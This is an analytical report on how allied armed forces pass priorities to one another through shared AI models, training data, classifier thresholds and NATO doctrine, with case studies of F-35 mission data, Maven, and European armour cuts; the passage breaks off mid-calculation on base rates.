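# How Shared Training Data and AI Models Pass One Ally's Priorities to Another

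## What allies share and what it means to pass on a priority

Allied armed forces share intelligence, equipment and ways of fighting, and they increasingly share AI models and the data used to train them. In a review of military AI cooperation between the United States and its partners, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists joint research, testing, staff exchanges, common standards and data sharing among the available tools. In this report, the supplier is the state or company that decides what goes into a dataset or what counts as a good answer from a model. The user state is the state or armed force that relies on that dataset or model. A priority is a standing judgement that one thing matters more than another, for instance that missiles deserve attention before artillery. Transmission occurs when a supplier's priority changes a user state's decision because the user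 state relied on the supplier's data or model.

The F-35 fighter, which the United States sells to many of its allies, shows how early the supplier makes its decisions. The aircraft depends on a mission data file. According to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, this file gives pilots information on the radars and surface-to-air missiles that may be in an area and how to counter them. A US general quoted by Defense Daily described it as a library of threats that helps inform even when to use weapons. US policy requires developers to produce these files inside the United States. Italy sent its first specialist to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2017, and a team that grew to eight has since finished the first Italian-made file. An air force that flies with a file made by someone else has accepted, before take-off, the maker's view of which radars to include and how to respond to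 each.

A supplier's choices are harder to see in a model that has learned from examples than in a mission data file, which is a reference library. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026) presents a workflow from NATO's military headquarters in Europe, where staff use Palantir's Maven Smart System. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* describes the platform as open to all 32 member states. The software takes in raw intelligence reports, extracts people, places and things, and suggests relationships between them in response to specific prompts. The result is a "red order of battle", a structured picture of the enemy's forces. The models listed as deployed in Gustave's slides include Mistral Small, from a French company, and Llama, from the American company Meta.

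In a hypothetical case that goes one step beyond the slides, an officer from a small coastal state asks such a model to rank the enemy units by the threat they pose, but does not say to whom or how soon. The ranking then depends on the text the model learned from, the answers its developers rewarded, and the categories the platform uses to sort incoming data. The supplier may therefore have settled much of the order months before the officer sees the list.

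### How developers build a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights using data, which are the examples the model learns from, and an objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

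Before training, developers collect text, images or other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and adjust how well the collection represents various topics and sources. During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, the usual task is to predict the next word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the phrase "the gravest threat is" continued with missiles nine times for every time it continued with artillery, and nothing else in the context helped. Training would push the model towards odds of nine to one, even if nobody had written that missiles matter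 more.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions usefully. In post-training, developers shape the model's answers by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to the preferences of human raters. If the raters like threat assessments that open with the enemy's long-range weapons, the model will tend to open more of its assessments that way.

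Others can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as X-ray images or a defence ministry's own reports. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. A state using such a system may therefore know which firm delivered it but little about the firm whose choices shaped its answers.

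### Doctrine and interoperability

Armed forces had ways of agreeing on priorities long before they had AI models. Doctrine is the set of principles that an armed force officially teaches for planning and fighting. Officers learn from it what to attack first, what to protect and who decides. Interoperability is the ability of different forces to operate together through compatible equipment, procedures and concepts.

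*Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) describes the alliance's three dimensions of interoperability. The technical dimension concerns equipment. For example, French observers must be able to send an enemy position to Spanish artillery in a usable format, or the guns may miss or hit friendly troops. The procedural dimension covers common doctrine, procedures and terminology, including shared expectations about who may authorise a strike. The human dimension covers language, trust and whether a subordinate can question an order. NATO grades interoperability from level 0, where forces cannot work together, through "deconflicted" and "compatible" to level 3, "integrated", where common networks, procedures and language remove the barriers. To reach level 3, member states can sign standardisation agreements, which commit them to a specified standard.

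A shared AI system appeals to allies largely because it could bring progress in all three dimensions at once. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, from September 2026, finds that AI can help coalitions build a common picture of the battlefield, support decisions about targets, clear information for release to partners and translate between languages. But the system also brings procedures with it, and an officer can't read a model's weights to find and object to a rule that puts missiles before artillery, as he or she could with a doctrine manual. More integration is also not always better. Deni and colleagues point out that in disaster relief, for example, forces may need to do little more than stay out of each other's way.

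### The route from data to decision

The coastal state's request illustrates each step by which one ally's priorities pass to another. In this invented case, the supplier is a large power whose bases are within range of the enemy's missiles, while the coastal state, as the user, worries most about guns that can close its only harbour.

| Step | What happens | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of data | The supplier chooses what to collect, keep and label | Reports on missile units far outnumber reports on coastal guns |
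| Choice of objective | The supplier chooses the score that training should improve | A missed missile launcher costs more than a missed gun battery |
| Post-training | Raters and written rules reward some answers over others | Raters who learned the supplier's doctrine prefer lists with missiles on top |
| Reuse | Another developer fine-tunes or distils the model | A contractor adds the user state's language and leaves the ranking as it was |
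| Advice | The user state puts a question to the model | The model ranks the launchers first and the guns fifth |
| Decision | A commander acts | The only spare surveillance drone goes to watch the launchers |

A priority can enter as late as post-training, and later steps can remove or override it. For example, the contractor might fine-tune the model on the coastal state's own threat assessments, or the commander might look at the list and still send the drone to the harbour.

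The choice of objective is the step outsiders most easily overlook, because it tends to look like quality control. *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026) records a US Army briefing on an exercise with 23 NATO nations. Colonel Jeff Pickler described a system that the Army is developing in-house to help process more than 1,500 targets a day, which is more than human staff can manage. Asked how his team trains it, Pickler said that for 100 sets of targets, the system's results should agree 90 to 95% of the time with those of a room full of analysts. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it also defines the right answer as the one the analysts would give, including their habitual priorities. Pickler did not say whose analysts they would be. If an ally's staff would have ranked the same targets differently, a higher score would not bring the system closer to that ally's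 priorities.

Choices also affect how the software presents advice. In the American version of Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen, people check the labels, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike. The user compares options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A state with few missiles might want the cost of replacing each one near the top of that comparison, but whether it appears there depends on whoever configured the software.

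### A test for transmission

A supplier state has passed a priority to a user state if the user state did not already hold that priority, the data or the model carries it, and the user state decided differently than it would have with another source.

Policy documents can often settle the first condition. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence research centre, argues that American and European priorities on military AI have diverged, with Washington increasingly putting speed first and rejecting regulatory constraints while Europeans concentrate on safe, transparent and accountable use. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep to principles the allies had agreed. So a distinct priority exists, at least on paper, but it concerns how to adopt AI and has little bearing on which enemy unit to watch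 first. A difference between strategies also does not show that any exported product reflects it.

The second condition requires someone to examine the data or probe the model, for example by describing the same unit in different positions and checking whether its rank changes. Pickler's system could plausibly meet this condition once it is finished, since its makers tune it towards particular analysts. It does not meet the third condition, because it was still in beta at the time of the briefing and nothing in the transcript indicates that an ally had acted on its output.

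The third condition is the hardest to test because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The cleanest method is to keep the staff, the question and the intelligence the same and change only the source. Investigators would have to repeat the trial, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and check that the ranking shifts towards the supplier's priority rather than varying at random. Equipment for a similar test already exists for the F-35. Aronson describes a laboratory at Eglin where simulators feed threat signals to the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment while staff watch what appears on the cockpit screen. In principle, a team could run the same scenario twice, once with an Italian file and once with another country's.

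"Another source" might mean a home-built model, a different ally's model or analysts working without a model, and the choice may change whether a priority counts as passed on. If two models learned from largely the same text, replacing one with the other will reveal little, because both reflect the same priority. Analysts who trained at the supplier's staff college are not a neutral baseline either, because they may have learned the priority there.

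The test also helps separate transmission from other reasons allies do the same thing, the most common of which is a shared threat. At the Army briefing, Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who commands the headquarters behind the exercise, described an alliance unified by the danger it has faced since February 2022. He wanted NATO to be able to stop 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones a day, a figure taken from what Russia has done in Ukraine. A Polish or Romanian planner who watched the same war could arrive at a similar number without any American software. In that case, changing the source would not change the planner's decision.

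Open pressure differs from the passing on of priorities because the user state knows what the supplier wants. RUSI's *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025) observes that many F-35 customers depend on the mission data files. A supplier that threatened to withhold them could extract concessions, but the user state would give way to avoid losing the files, and their contents would play no part. Disputes over terms of use are also a form of open pressure. CSIS recounts how Anthropic, whose Claude models powered Maven's language functions, refused to let the Pentagon put them to "any lawful use" and kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The dispute concerned a supplier's priority, but both sides could identify and contest it. Pressure can still lead to transmission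 when a state keeps a partner's system for fear of a quarrel and so continues to receive its rankings.

Deliberate copying is the case most similar to passing on a priority through a model. A government may study an ally's way of ranking targets, judge it better than its own and adopt it, as states do when they sign a standardisation agreement. Its decisions then move closer to the ally's. But the government now holds the priority itself and would apply it with any model, so changing suppliers would not change its decisions. The distinction is less clear when a state chooses to buy a system without knowing which priorities are built into it, because agreeing to the purchase is weak evidence that the state accepts every ranking in the system.

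### When a partner's priority does no harm

Adopting an ally's priority can improve the user state's decisions, because the supplier may have better sensors, longer experience of the enemy or a clearer view of a danger that the user state has neglected. Relying on an ally can also help a state learn to do the work itself. Lieutenant Colonel Alessandro Macculi, who led the Italian team at Eglin, told Aronson that the team's first file would have taken much longer without American knowledge, training and education.

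Some uniformity is useful even where no partner's view is better than the others'. Robert Kraus, who directs the complex where seven partner nations work on their files, said that "every nation approaches things somewhat differently", and also that nobody will ever fight alone. According to the defence news site Warrior Maven, each country tailors its files to its own threats, while developers pursue a common library so that all F-35s can share targets. Britain, Australia and Canada have taken a middle course. They run a combined mission data centre of their own, also at Eglin, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024).

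Whether a borrowed priority harms the state that adopts it depends on what it displaces. The coastal state has only one drone, so following a list with missile launchers on top leaves the harbour unwatched. If it had a dozen, the same list would do no damage, because the state could watch both the launchers and the guns.

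## How alliance doctrine carried American priorities before AI

Researchers can more easily study how allies adopted one another's priorities through doctrine than through AI, because an army that changes its view of what it needs buys some weapons and scraps others, and these can be counted. In the best-documented NATO cases, the priorities came from the United States.

### How American ideas enter NATO doctrine

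NATO's main doctrine is a set of allied joint publications, where "joint" means that they apply to land, sea and air forces together. *U.S. Joint Doctrine Development and Influence on NATO* (Katsos, 2021) traces the system for writing them to an American model. In 1986 Congress made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for US joint doctrine, and the chairman gave the work to a directorate called J7. NATO built a similar system in the mid-1990s, with about 35 publications. Those at the top level cover general principles, those at the next level cover functions such as intelligence, and those below cover more detailed subjects.

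American content enters NATO doctrine at the drafting stage. When NATO circulates a draft of one of its upper-level publications, J7 bases the American comments on the existing US publication, and its staff work with other countries to keep the differences between US and NATO doctrine small. J7 has also led the US delegation in the working group for allied doctrine and on the board that settles terminology. Some influence comes before drafting, because NATO liaison officers have attended the twice-yearly US planning conference on doctrine and used what they learned there to improve the alliance's own system.

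The other members do not have to accept American proposals. Every member has a vote (there were 30 when Katsos was writing), and members decide by consensus. Katsos considers this a weakness because consensus tends to water down the text, but it also protects small allies by letting them hold up passages that do not suit them. Doing so takes staff, however. Katsos estimates that fully revising one NATO publication costs about $100,000 and takes 2,000 working hours, plus 500 hours for the text's custodian. A country with a handful of doctrine writers has to choose which paragraphs to contest, and a member that arrives with a finished text has an advantage over one that arrives with comments.

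A definition can bring a way of planning with it. NATO defines a "centre of gravity" as whatever gives a country or force its freedom of action, physical strength or will to fight, and planners look for the enemy's so that they can attack it. In *The Interoperability of Future Operational Concepts of NATO Forces*, Echevarria of the US Army War College found that this followed the US definition almost word for word. He also argues that both versions misread the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who meant a focal point where forces come together and applied the idea only to wars fought to defeat the enemy completely. American commanders had already struggled with the term in the 1991 Gulf War. The campaign commander identified three Iraqi centres of gravity, while his air commander drew up twelve sets of targets and matched a centre of gravity to each. If Echevarria is right, NATO's members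 agreed by consensus to an American misreading, and the voting procedure would not have alerted them to it.

Changes in American doctrine reach NATO slowly. In the decade after 2001, the alliance took about a year and a half to pick up changes in the US system, and the two have since diverged. By 2021, NATO's doctrine library had grown by 23% in ten years, while J7 had cut the American one by 15% in two years. Katsos suggests that the alliance's military commands could vote in NATO's doctrine working group instead of the 30 governments. This would speed up the work but remove one of the points at which a government can refuse another's priorities.

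### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

Shared publications are only one reason armed forces come to resemble each other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three routes by which organisations in the same field become alike. The first is pressure to meet the expectations of others on which an organisation depends. The second is imitation, in which an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that appears successful. The third is professional norms, as people with similar training and contacts come to agree on what good work looks like and reshape their organisations to match.

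The Norwegian air force experienced all of these between 1999 and 2011. *Beyond the manual* (Nisser, 2026) reconstructs this period from archives and 22 interviews. The pressure began in 1999, when Norway sent six F-16 fighters to NATO's Kosovo air campaign. Their pilots had trained only to defend against other aircraft, and they flew more than 350 sorties without any combat, mostly in circles over the Adriatic. NATO's air commander afterwards placed Norway in the "B-team". In his view, the real contributors could strike targets in the air and on the ground, at any hour and in all weather. The head of the Norwegian air force concluded that all of NATO expected his pilots to be able to attack ground targets.

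The Norwegians looked to the Dutch as a model because the Dutch already had experience from Kosovo. When both countries deployed F-16s for the war in Afghanistan in 2002, the Norwegians relied on pooled targeting equipment and learned from the Dutch how to select and process targets. A priority that the United States promotes can therefore reach one small ally through another, with no American directly involved.

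Professional norms spread through shared courses. Norwegian pilots attended a weapons instructor course with partner air forces, flew in the American exercise Red Flag and brought home tactics from exchange postings. Echevarria's interviews in Britain, France, Germany and the United States suggest a similar process. He asked officers about "rapid decisive operations", then a new American concept, and found that their opinions differed more by service than by nationality. Royal Air Force and US Air Force officers welcomed the idea much more warmly than soldiers, sailors and marines did. Echevarria warns that the interviews were informal and indicate at most a possible trend.

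### Transformation and counterinsurgency

In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, all of these routes carried similar priorities. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, ran a programme called Transformation to create lighter forces that could deploy quickly over long distances and strike precisely. *The Rise of Military Transformation* (Osinga, 2010) describes the ideas behind it. Network-centric warfare links sensors, commanders and weapons, so that scattered units share one picture of the battlefield and can fire at the same target without gathering in one place. In effects-based operations, planners choose an attack for how it should change the enemy's behaviour or organisation, and destruction is only one way to achieve that change.

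Rumsfeld told the allies that NATO would have to take on new missions and improve its capabilities to stay relevant. At a summit in Prague in November 2002, the alliance adopted Transformation as its own programme. It then set up Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, under an American admiral close to Rumsfeld. The command's British deputy said that the alliance's capabilities had to "stay consistent with US military thinking and development". NATO also created a rapid response force, partly because the units that members sent to it would have to become interoperable. Osinga observes that when NATO documents described Transformation as the future of the alliance, readers could take this as a hope but also as a threat.

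European governments had their own reasons to agree. Kosovo had been a small operation, yet NATO would have lacked effective command facilities without American support. Only a small share of Europe's troops could deploy abroad.

Counterinsurgency followed as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went on. NATO took its approach partly from the US Army's 2006 field manual. Soldiers clear an area of insurgents, hold it and then build up government there, so that the population has less reason to support the insurgents. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, complained in January 2008 that most European forces had trained for the Fulda Gap, the corridor in Germany through which NATO had once expected a Soviet invasion. Patrolling Afghan villages requires infantry and well-protected vehicles far more than tanks. Nemeth (2026) reports in *Imitating US Doctrine Cost Europe Its Heavy Combat Power* that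 by the early 2010s the Netherlands had given up all its tanks and Denmark much of its heavy equipment.

### Counting the missing tanks

Nemeth, a lecturer at King's College London and a former planner in Hungary's defence ministry, tries to measure the harm this change of doctrine did. The article covers Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, which lead NATO's battlegroups in the three Baltic states, widely regarded as the most exposed part of the alliance.

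The calculation multiplies the number of heavy weapons per soldier in 2001 by the size of each army in 2022, then compares the result with what the army actually had. The weapons are tanks, heavy artillery and infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into battle and support them with their own guns. Using 2022 troop numbers accounts for the shrinking of British and German forces, and Nemeth attributes the remaining difference to doctrine.

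In 2001 the British Army had 636 tanks and 113,950 troops, or 5.58 tanks for every thousand. By 2022 it was down to 81,800 troops. At the old ratio it would have had 81.8 × 5.58, or about 457 tanks. It actually had 227, so Nemeth counts 230 tanks as the price of the new doctrine. The same calculation for all three countries gives these results:

| | Tanks, 2022 | Tanks at 2001 ratio | Heavy artillery, 2022 | Heavy artillery at 2001 ratio | Infantry fighting vehicles, 2022 | Infantry fighting vehicles at 2001 ratio |
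|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 82 | 138 | 37 | 70 | 550 | 0 |
| Germany | 284 | 746 | 162 | 304 | 674 | 624 |
| United Kingdom | 227 | 457 | 124 | 222 | 388 | 421 |
| Total | 593 | 1,341 | 323 | 596 | 1,612 | 1,045 |

Together the three countries would have had about 1,340 tanks instead of 593. But they would have had fewer infantry fighting vehicles, because the borrowed doctrine left Canada better equipped in that category. Canada had none in 2001 and acquired about 550 wheeled ones, which account for almost all of the difference. Nemeth thinks Canada would probably not have done so without the war in Afghanistan and NATO's new emphasis on mobility and protection.

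Nemeth prices the gap using an estimate from two research institutes, Bruegel and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, that Europe would need at least 1,400 tanks, 2,000 infantry fighting vehicles and 700 heavy artillery pieces to prevent a rapid Russian breakthrough in the Baltic states. Recent contracts suggest about €28 million for a new German tank, €10.9 million for a South Korean howitzer and €11.6 million for an infantry fighting vehicle of the type Denmark has ordered. At these prices, the three countries would have to spend €31.2 billion to reach the target from their 2022 holdings. If they had kept their 2001 ratios, they would have to spend €13.9 billion.

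Europe would not have saved the full €17.3 billion difference, because keeping about 750 extra tanks for two decades would have meant paying to maintain and modernise them, and Nemeth prices only new purchases. However, the difference should probably be larger, because Nemeth prices the missing infantry fighting vehicles as tracked ones, while the 2022 count includes Canada's wheeled vehicles. Without those, the bill based on actual holdings would rise to about €37.6 billion. The article also counts whole fleets, although only 60 to 70% of such equipment is normally ready for action, and assumes that the three countries would send everything they had to the Baltic.

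### How much of the loss came from doctrine

Nemeth's conclusion depends on the assumption that, without the American doctrine, the three armies would have kept their 2001 mix of troops and weapons. The article also gives figures for 1990, so readers can check whether that mix was stable.

| | Tanks per 1,000 troops, 1990 | 2001 | 2022 | Heavy artillery per 1,000 troops, 1990 | 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
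| Canada | 4.9 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 16.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Britain and Germany were already cutting tanks faster than troops before 2001. If their ratios of tanks to troops had kept falling at the same yearly rate, Britain would have had about 196 tanks in 2022 and Germany about 405. They actually had 227 and 284. On this assumption, the new doctrine could explain none of the British loss and about 121 of the lost German tanks, rather than 462.

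A trend drawn through two years is also an unreliable baseline. The end of the Cold War was a single event, and the cuts that followed might not have continued at the same pace for another two decades. In its 1998 defence review, Britain planned to keep the ability to deploy an armoured division and expected no major change in the army's structure. American influence was also present in the 1990s. Nemeth notes that James Baker, then US secretary of state, and General John Galvin, NATO's American commander in Europe, helped steer the alliance towards more mobile and flexible forces at the start of the decade. Even so, the early decline makes it hard to attribute every missing tank to the doctrine of the 2000s, and Nemeth's total for tanks is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

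The artillery figures support Nemeth better. In both Britain and Germany, the number of heavy guns and rocket launchers per thousand troops rose during the 1990s and fell steeply after 2001. The trend reversed in the same period that the doctrine changed, and a steady post-Cold War decline cannot explain that reversal. Part of the British rise came from replacing lighter guns with heavier ones, but that does not explain the later fall.

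Tight budgets could have produced some of the same pattern. Nemeth draws on a 2001 article by Michael Alexander and Timothy Garden, who argued that a defence budget that only matches general inflation buys less every year, because the costs of soldiers and modern weapons rise faster than other prices. They expected the number of British frontline personnel to fall by about half by 2020. It fell by 27% between 2001 and 2022. Nemeth's method accounts for the loss of troops, but not for the possibility that a ministry short of money would cut tanks more deeply than infantry because tanks cost so much to replace. Nemeth also quotes a 2014 analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that attributed the Dutch decision to scrap all tanks to the budget.

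The effects of budget and doctrine are also hard to separate. A ministry that has to save money must decide what to cut, and tanks are an easy choice if its doctrine treats them as a relic of the Cold War. A shortage of money may then be why the ministry made a cut, but it chose tanks because of its doctrine.

The perceived threat had changed as well. A large war in Europe seemed improbable, and all three of Nemeth's countries had soldiers in Afghanistan who needed equipment for that war. Farrell, Rynning and Terriff, in their history of the American, British and French armies since the Cold War, describe the move towards expeditionary and networked forces as a response to strategic and technological changes that all three armies faced. The French army moved in this direction even though the French officers whom Echevarria interviewed, unlike the British ones, generally needed the newest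 American concepts explained before they could comment on them. This suggests that circumstances explain much of the change. But Echevarria also reports that the French, German and British militaries had all absorbed the broad American vision of future war, so the French case does not cleanly separate the effect of circumstances from that of American ideas. A better comparison would match armies that faced the same threat and had similar budgets but followed American doctrine to different degrees.

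Many European leaders also had a political motive for accepting the American programme, which had little to do with the merits of light forces. According to Nemeth, they feared that NATO might drift apart and hoped to keep the United States engaged in Europe. Çelik (2024), in *Politics of Interoperability in NATO (1949-2023)*, argues that Washington put interoperability at the heart of NATO cooperation and gained from it militarily, economically and politically. To the extent that this motive was decisive, the case belongs under open pressure. Nemeth accepts that the allies could in principle have refused, kept more of their heavy forces and sent fewer troops to Iraq and Afghanistan.

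They were less able to foresee how long the consequences would last. In May 2025 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, urged Britain to concentrate its forces on the Euro-Atlantic region, although the previous administration had encouraged Europeans to play a military role in Asia. An ally can change its advice in one meeting, but the armies that followed the earlier advice will need years and many billions of euros to replace what they gave up.

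### Where allies went their own way

European armed forces remained different from the American ones despite American influence. *A transformation gap?* (Terriff, Osinga and Farrell, 2010), a collection of studies of European NATO members including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, found very large differences in how far and how fast their forces had changed. Part of the reason was money. Terriff and colleagues point out that European states could not match American investment in new military technology.

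Some of the adaptation took place inside NATO. Osinga writes that many of the alliance's papers on networks drew openly on the work of Rumsfeld's in-house think tanks. But European forces were reluctant, for financial and operational reasons, to make networks central to how they fought, and NATO settled on a milder concept called "network-enabled capability". It also broadened effects-based operations to include political, economic and civil measures, most of which are outside NATO's control.

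National motives also mattered. Wiesner (2011), in *Importing the American way of war?*, compared how the British and German armed forces took up network-centric warfare. The British adopted it to become more effective and efficient, while the Germans did so mainly to preserve their legitimacy as an institution. Wiesner (2013), in a book of the same title, reports that the two also differed in timing, pace, implementation and how closely they followed the American concept. An organisation that adopts an idea to protect its standing may change its vocabulary more than its practice, so counting American terms in its documents could overestimate how far its priorities had moved.

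The same caution applies to newer language. Morgan-Owen, Fox and Gould note in *Sources of military change* that "multi-domain" thinking, which treats land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as parts of one fight, is prominent in British doctrinal publications that promise unprecedented change. Nisser sees a risk that forward-looking American and NATO doctrines of this kind will have little practical effect.

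His Norwegian case shows why. The air force needed to change after Kosovo, its leaders wanted change and it had a long tradition of writing doctrine. Scholars expect doctrine to drive reform under these conditions. But the doctrine it published in 2002 devoted 24 pages to the struggle for control of the air and only four to attacks on surface forces. The head of the air force saw the document as an academic product and preferred to change the service through direct command, and officers read it as a textbook. In the 1980s, by contrast, the US Army taught its AirLand Battle doctrine at its staff college, trained with it and assessed units by how closely they followed it.

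The Norwegian air force still changed. In 2011 its F-16s dropped 588 bombs on Libya, and Norway was willing to strike targets that other countries declined. Nisser found that operations, exercises and allies' training manuals caused most of the change, while the doctrine contributed indirectly by provoking debate. Inge Kampenes, a retired general, recalled that after Afghanistan the air force adjusted its training to "what we thought NATO wanted" and bought weapons accordingly.

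Armies can also agree on a text and still understand it differently. "Mission command" means, roughly, that a commander sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. In *Is NATO Land Operations Doctrine Aiming Too High?*, Verhaeghe (2021) explains that the Americans borrowed the idea from German practice and that NATO then borrowed it from the Americans, each time with little regard for the military culture it came from. Verhaeghe, a Belgian officer, taught a related NATO concept, the "manoeuvrist approach", which calls for applying strength against an enemy's weak points. In classes of 20 to 25 officers from about ten countries, he often got as many definitions of it as there were officers.

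On one deployment the confusion had practical consequences. Verhaeghe's company was in a battalion of three nationalities that was ordered in the middle of the night to move into a city. Nobody told him the mission. The company eventually learned that it was to help seal off an area during a search meant to prevent a terrorist attack, but it had no exact location or description of the target. One of his soldiers waved a passing car away from the column, and the driver turned out to be the man they were looking for. Belgian soldiers were used to learning the purpose of an operation and working out the rest themselves, but their multinational superiors had given them only instructions. Verhaeghe adds that the opposite mistake, giving broad freedom to troops who expect detailed orders, could be more dangerous.

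He has no such complaint about NATO's standard procedures for demolition charges, which let an infantry unit from one country take over charges that another country's engineers had prepared, without a shared philosophy of command. Some smaller members build their national doctrine on NATO's, while others seem to ignore it at home, but all of them can fill in the same form. An ally's priorities are more likely to arrive intact when a form or a piece of equipment fixes them than when officers have to interpret a phrase. Software standards, as a successor to doctrine, can fix much more than a form can.

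## How a partner's filters, labels and error costs shape what a user sees

Some military software does a single job, such as marking vehicles in a drone image or picking one phone call out of the traffic on a satellite link. Engineers call these systems narrow, unlike general-purpose models, which answer questions on almost any subject. A supplier's priorities shape what a narrow system shows and what it leaves out, but the user can't see what was left out.

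### Categories, places and labellers

Most target-recognition systems learn from examples that people have labelled. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, explains that training then reduces a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. An output therefore counts as correct in training whenever it matches the label a person chose.

That person works from a list of categories. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the categories on its list. If the list contains missile launchers, tanks and trucks but no coastal guns, the system will report a coastal gun as one of those three or treat it as background. The user can make the system more sensitive, but no setting will make it label an object "coastal gun".

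Developers also choose which places and seasons the data cover. In one of the studies behind Vasankari's thesis, models for recognising objects in sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. Even good recordings from one sea may not suit another, because temperature and salt content change how sound travels through water. Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, point out that battlefields seldom yield complete, high-quality data. Their example is a drone company whose flight logs from a war zone record how enemy jamming disrupted the link to the operator. A developer without such logs can't easily teach a drone to cope with jamming.

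Gaps like these are often just technical weaknesses, but they can reflect the supplier's priorities, because a supplier with limited time and money will usually collect data first where its own forces need the system.

Labelling is hardest when the category concerns intent, because "hostile" is a judgement about what is in the picture, whereas "truck" only describes it. Suppose three analysts look at a boat with a covered deck and two of them call it hostile. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the training data record the boat as hostile and omit the third analyst's doubt. If the developer keeps the proportions, the model learns a probability closer to two thirds. When the two analysts come from the supplier state and the third from the user state, the majority rule will adopt the supplier's label every time they split this way.

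### Where to set the alarm

Many systems give each object a score between 0 and 1 and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Raising an alert is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Staying silent is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. An alert is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

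*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Only their ratio matters, so costs of 10 and 40 give the same threshold as costs of 1 and 4.

The coastal state from the earlier example buys a system that watches for enemy attack boats. The supplier built it to protect warships at sea, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of the crew's attention but a miss could lead to the loss of a ship. The supplier therefore sets the error costs at 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, and the system alerts when the estimated probability of an attack boat is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In the coastal state, an alert closes the only harbour for an afternoon, while guards inspect every boat at the harbour mouth and will probably catch one that the system missed. The state's error costs are 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, so the system should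 alert there only when the probability is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

If a boat receives a score of 0.5, the supplier's expected cost is 0.5 with an alert and 2 without one. The coastal state's expected cost is 2 with an alert and 0.5 without one, so the supplier should choose to alert and the coastal state should not. If the system uses the supplier's threshold, it will issue an alert and the harbour will close, which quadruples the coastal state's expected cost. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 60% of boats would fall between the two thresholds, and using the supplier's threshold would raise the coastal state's average cost per boat from 0.4 to 1.3.

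The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 50% of the boats scored 0.5 are hostile, 20% of those scored 0.2, and so on. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm, that each kind of mistake always does the same amount of harm, and that one alert does not affect the next. The last assumption fails for a state with a single patrol boat, because a boat sent to a false alarm at noon may be unavailable for a real threat at one o'clock.

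A user can ask to see a threshold, but developers can also build error costs into the training, where they are harder to find. For example, they might reduce misses by making the loss function count every hostile boat four times. If the loss function uses the logarithmic penalty described earlier for language models, which developers also use for classifiers, the model minimizes its loss by reporting odds four times too high. The odds are the probability that a boat is hostile divided by the probability that it is not. A boat with a 20% chance of being hostile has odds of 1 to 4, but the model reports odds of 1 to 1, which is a score of 0.5.

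A coastal state that knew about the weighting could divide the odds by four and then apply its own threshold. Otherwise it would have to test the system on boats whose identity it already knew.

### When hostile boats are rarer

A score that is calibrated in one place may be badly wrong in another, even if the system works as designed. For example, 20% of the boats in the supplier's waters might be hostile, compared with 2% in the coastal state's.

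Of 10,000 boats in the supplier's waters, 2,000 are hostile and 8,000 harmless. Suppose the system gives a score of 0.5 to 200 of each, which is 10% of the hostile boats and 2.5% of the harmless ones. Of 10,000 boats in the coastal state's waters, 200 are hostile and 9,800 harmless. At the same percentages, the system gives a score of 0.5 to 20 hostile boats and 245 harmless ones, so only about 7.5% of the boats with that score are hostile.

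The same result follows from the odds. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Dividing by the supplier's base rate, which is 1 to 4 in odds, and multiplying by the coastal state's, which is 1 to 49, gives 4 to 49, or 7.5%. Working backwards gives the score at which each party should raise an alert in each place:

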